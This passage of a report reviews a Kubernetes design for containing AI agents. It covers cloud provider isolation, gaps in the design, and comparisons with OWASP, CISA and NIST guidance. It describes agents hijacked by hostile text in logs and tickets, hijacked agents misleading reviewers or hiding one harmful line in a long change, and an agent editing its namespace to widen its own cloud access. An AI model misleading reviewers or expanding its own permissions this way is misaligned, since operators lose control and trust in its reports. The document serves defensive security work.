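Most of the design runs unchanged on the three large providers' Kubernetes services, but the providers differ in how much of the isolation they supply. The paper describes their services as of late 2026.

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox isolation | None, so the customer installs gVisor or Kata | Kata, on machines running Azure Linux | gVisor |
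| Agent Sandbox | Customer runs the open-source version | Customer runs the open-source version | Google manages it |
| Limiting outgoing traffic by website name | Needs extra software | Paid add-on | Included with Google's newer network system |

Google's service requires the least work and can supply a prepared sandbox in under a second. On Amazon's EKS, customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves. Amazon isolates agents in microVMs on AgentCore, but that is a separate product, so EKS customers do not get this protection automatically.

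Rules restricting outgoing traffic need to use domain names because a website's IP addresses change. Microsoft warns that its built-in version of such rules may cause slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod, and Google's allows at most 50 IP addresses for each domain name.

All three providers can link an agent's account in the cluster to a cloud role without a stored key. They keep the link in different places, which affects who can change it. Podala Narasimha advises giving the platform team control of the link, because an agent that can edit its own namespace might otherwise be able to give itself more cloud access.

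### What the design leaves open

Podala Narasimha does not measure how often attacks succeed against the design or how much it slows an agent down. He proposes a Kubernetes version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with hostile text in logs, tickets and tool descriptions. Testers would add the layers one at a time and record how many attacks and ordinary tasks succeed. They would also switch off the upper layers to see whether a lower one can stop an attack on its own, as the admission rule should in the checkout example.

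Strict rules may also block a lot of useful work. They did when researchers tested Kairos without its second model, though the results on a real cluster could differ.

Some harmful actions comply with every rule. An attacker who cannot scale the checkout service to zero might request one copy when the shop needs six. The admission rule would allow this, so the engineer reviewing the request would have to notice the problem. A company could set a higher minimum for important services, but it cannot write a rule for every bad decision.

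A hijacked agent can also mislead people. It might blame an outage on the wrong service, or propose a long configuration change with one harmful line. The proposal causes no damage until somebody accepts it, so the protection depends on how well people review it. CaMeL has the same weakness when its reader writes a false summary.

The agent must also send text to the model provider, and that text may include confidential material from logs and tickets. Removing secrets at the source reduces what is exposed, and contracts can restrict what the provider does with the text it receives. A network rule that allows traffic to the provider may not distinguish the company's account there from an attacker's. For Google's models, another control can limit where data goes even when a request carries valid credentials.

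The additional software brings its own risks. A flaw in the gateway, the policy engine or the sandbox could undermine the rules that depend on it. The rules are also spread over several systems and can become inconsistent, so that the gateway blocks an action that the cluster still allows.

### How it compares with official guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) in December 2025 after consulting more than 100 specialists. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* presents the list as a response to that year's incidents, including the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the database deletion on Replit, and a tampered version of Amazon's coding extension that sent data-wiping instructions to nearly a million developers.

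Podala Narasimha loosely bases his list of ten threats on OWASP's list, which covers all kinds of agents, but he links each threat to specific Kubernetes controls. For every threat, at least one main control operates outside the agent. This is his own assessment, and he reports no attempt by attackers or testers to disprove it.

Much of the design matches the six agencies' guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1. The guidance recommends a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, separate roles for reading and acting, a permission check at each request, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. It also recommends that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In the Kubernetes design, they set this in the gateway's policy.

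The agencies are more cautious and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out changing a live payment system. A company could follow both documents by letting agents read production systems and propose changes, but not make them. Podala Narasimha also suggests starting this way and giving agents more powers as evidence accumulates.

The agencies put more trust in models as safeguards. They recommend having agents check each other's output and suggest that agreement among several agents could authorize moderate-risk actions. This may catch random errors, but agents that use the same model and read the same hostile log line could all make the same mistake, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a fixed rule.

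NIST's work on agents is less complete. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the intended result as a practical guide based on commercially available technology. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, continued a series NIST began in August.

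Other recent guidance covers related problems. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on final recommendations for issuing, checking and revoking access tokens. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to counter them.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. It recommends confirming that containment works before restarting an agent, a step OpenAI failed to take in July. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover an attack through the hostile log line, but it could cover an agent that broke its limits on its own initiative.

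### What is binding

None of these documents requires a private company to adopt the Kubernetes design or any particular part of it.

| Source | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Main risks of agents | Published guidance |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Adopting agents | Published recommendations |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Incidents in training and testing | Published, voluntary |
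| NIST and CISA, as reported by Jadhav | Access tokens | Final recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers |
| Booth and colleagues | Agent identity | Draft proposal, comments closed in April |
| NIST | Attacks on agents | Draft, comments open until December 18 |

The six agencies also disclaim liability for losses from relying on their guidance. NIST's framework for managing AI risk, on which Huang and colleagues based their design, is voluntary too.

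A recommendation can also become binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it. The same could happen to any standards that come out of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST launched the initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and research on how agents prove their identity.

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, but that probably excludes an agent that scales an online shop's checkout service. California's SB 53 covers large developers' models but not the permissions a customer gives an agent. Most companies therefore still decide for themselves whether to let an agent change a production cluster.
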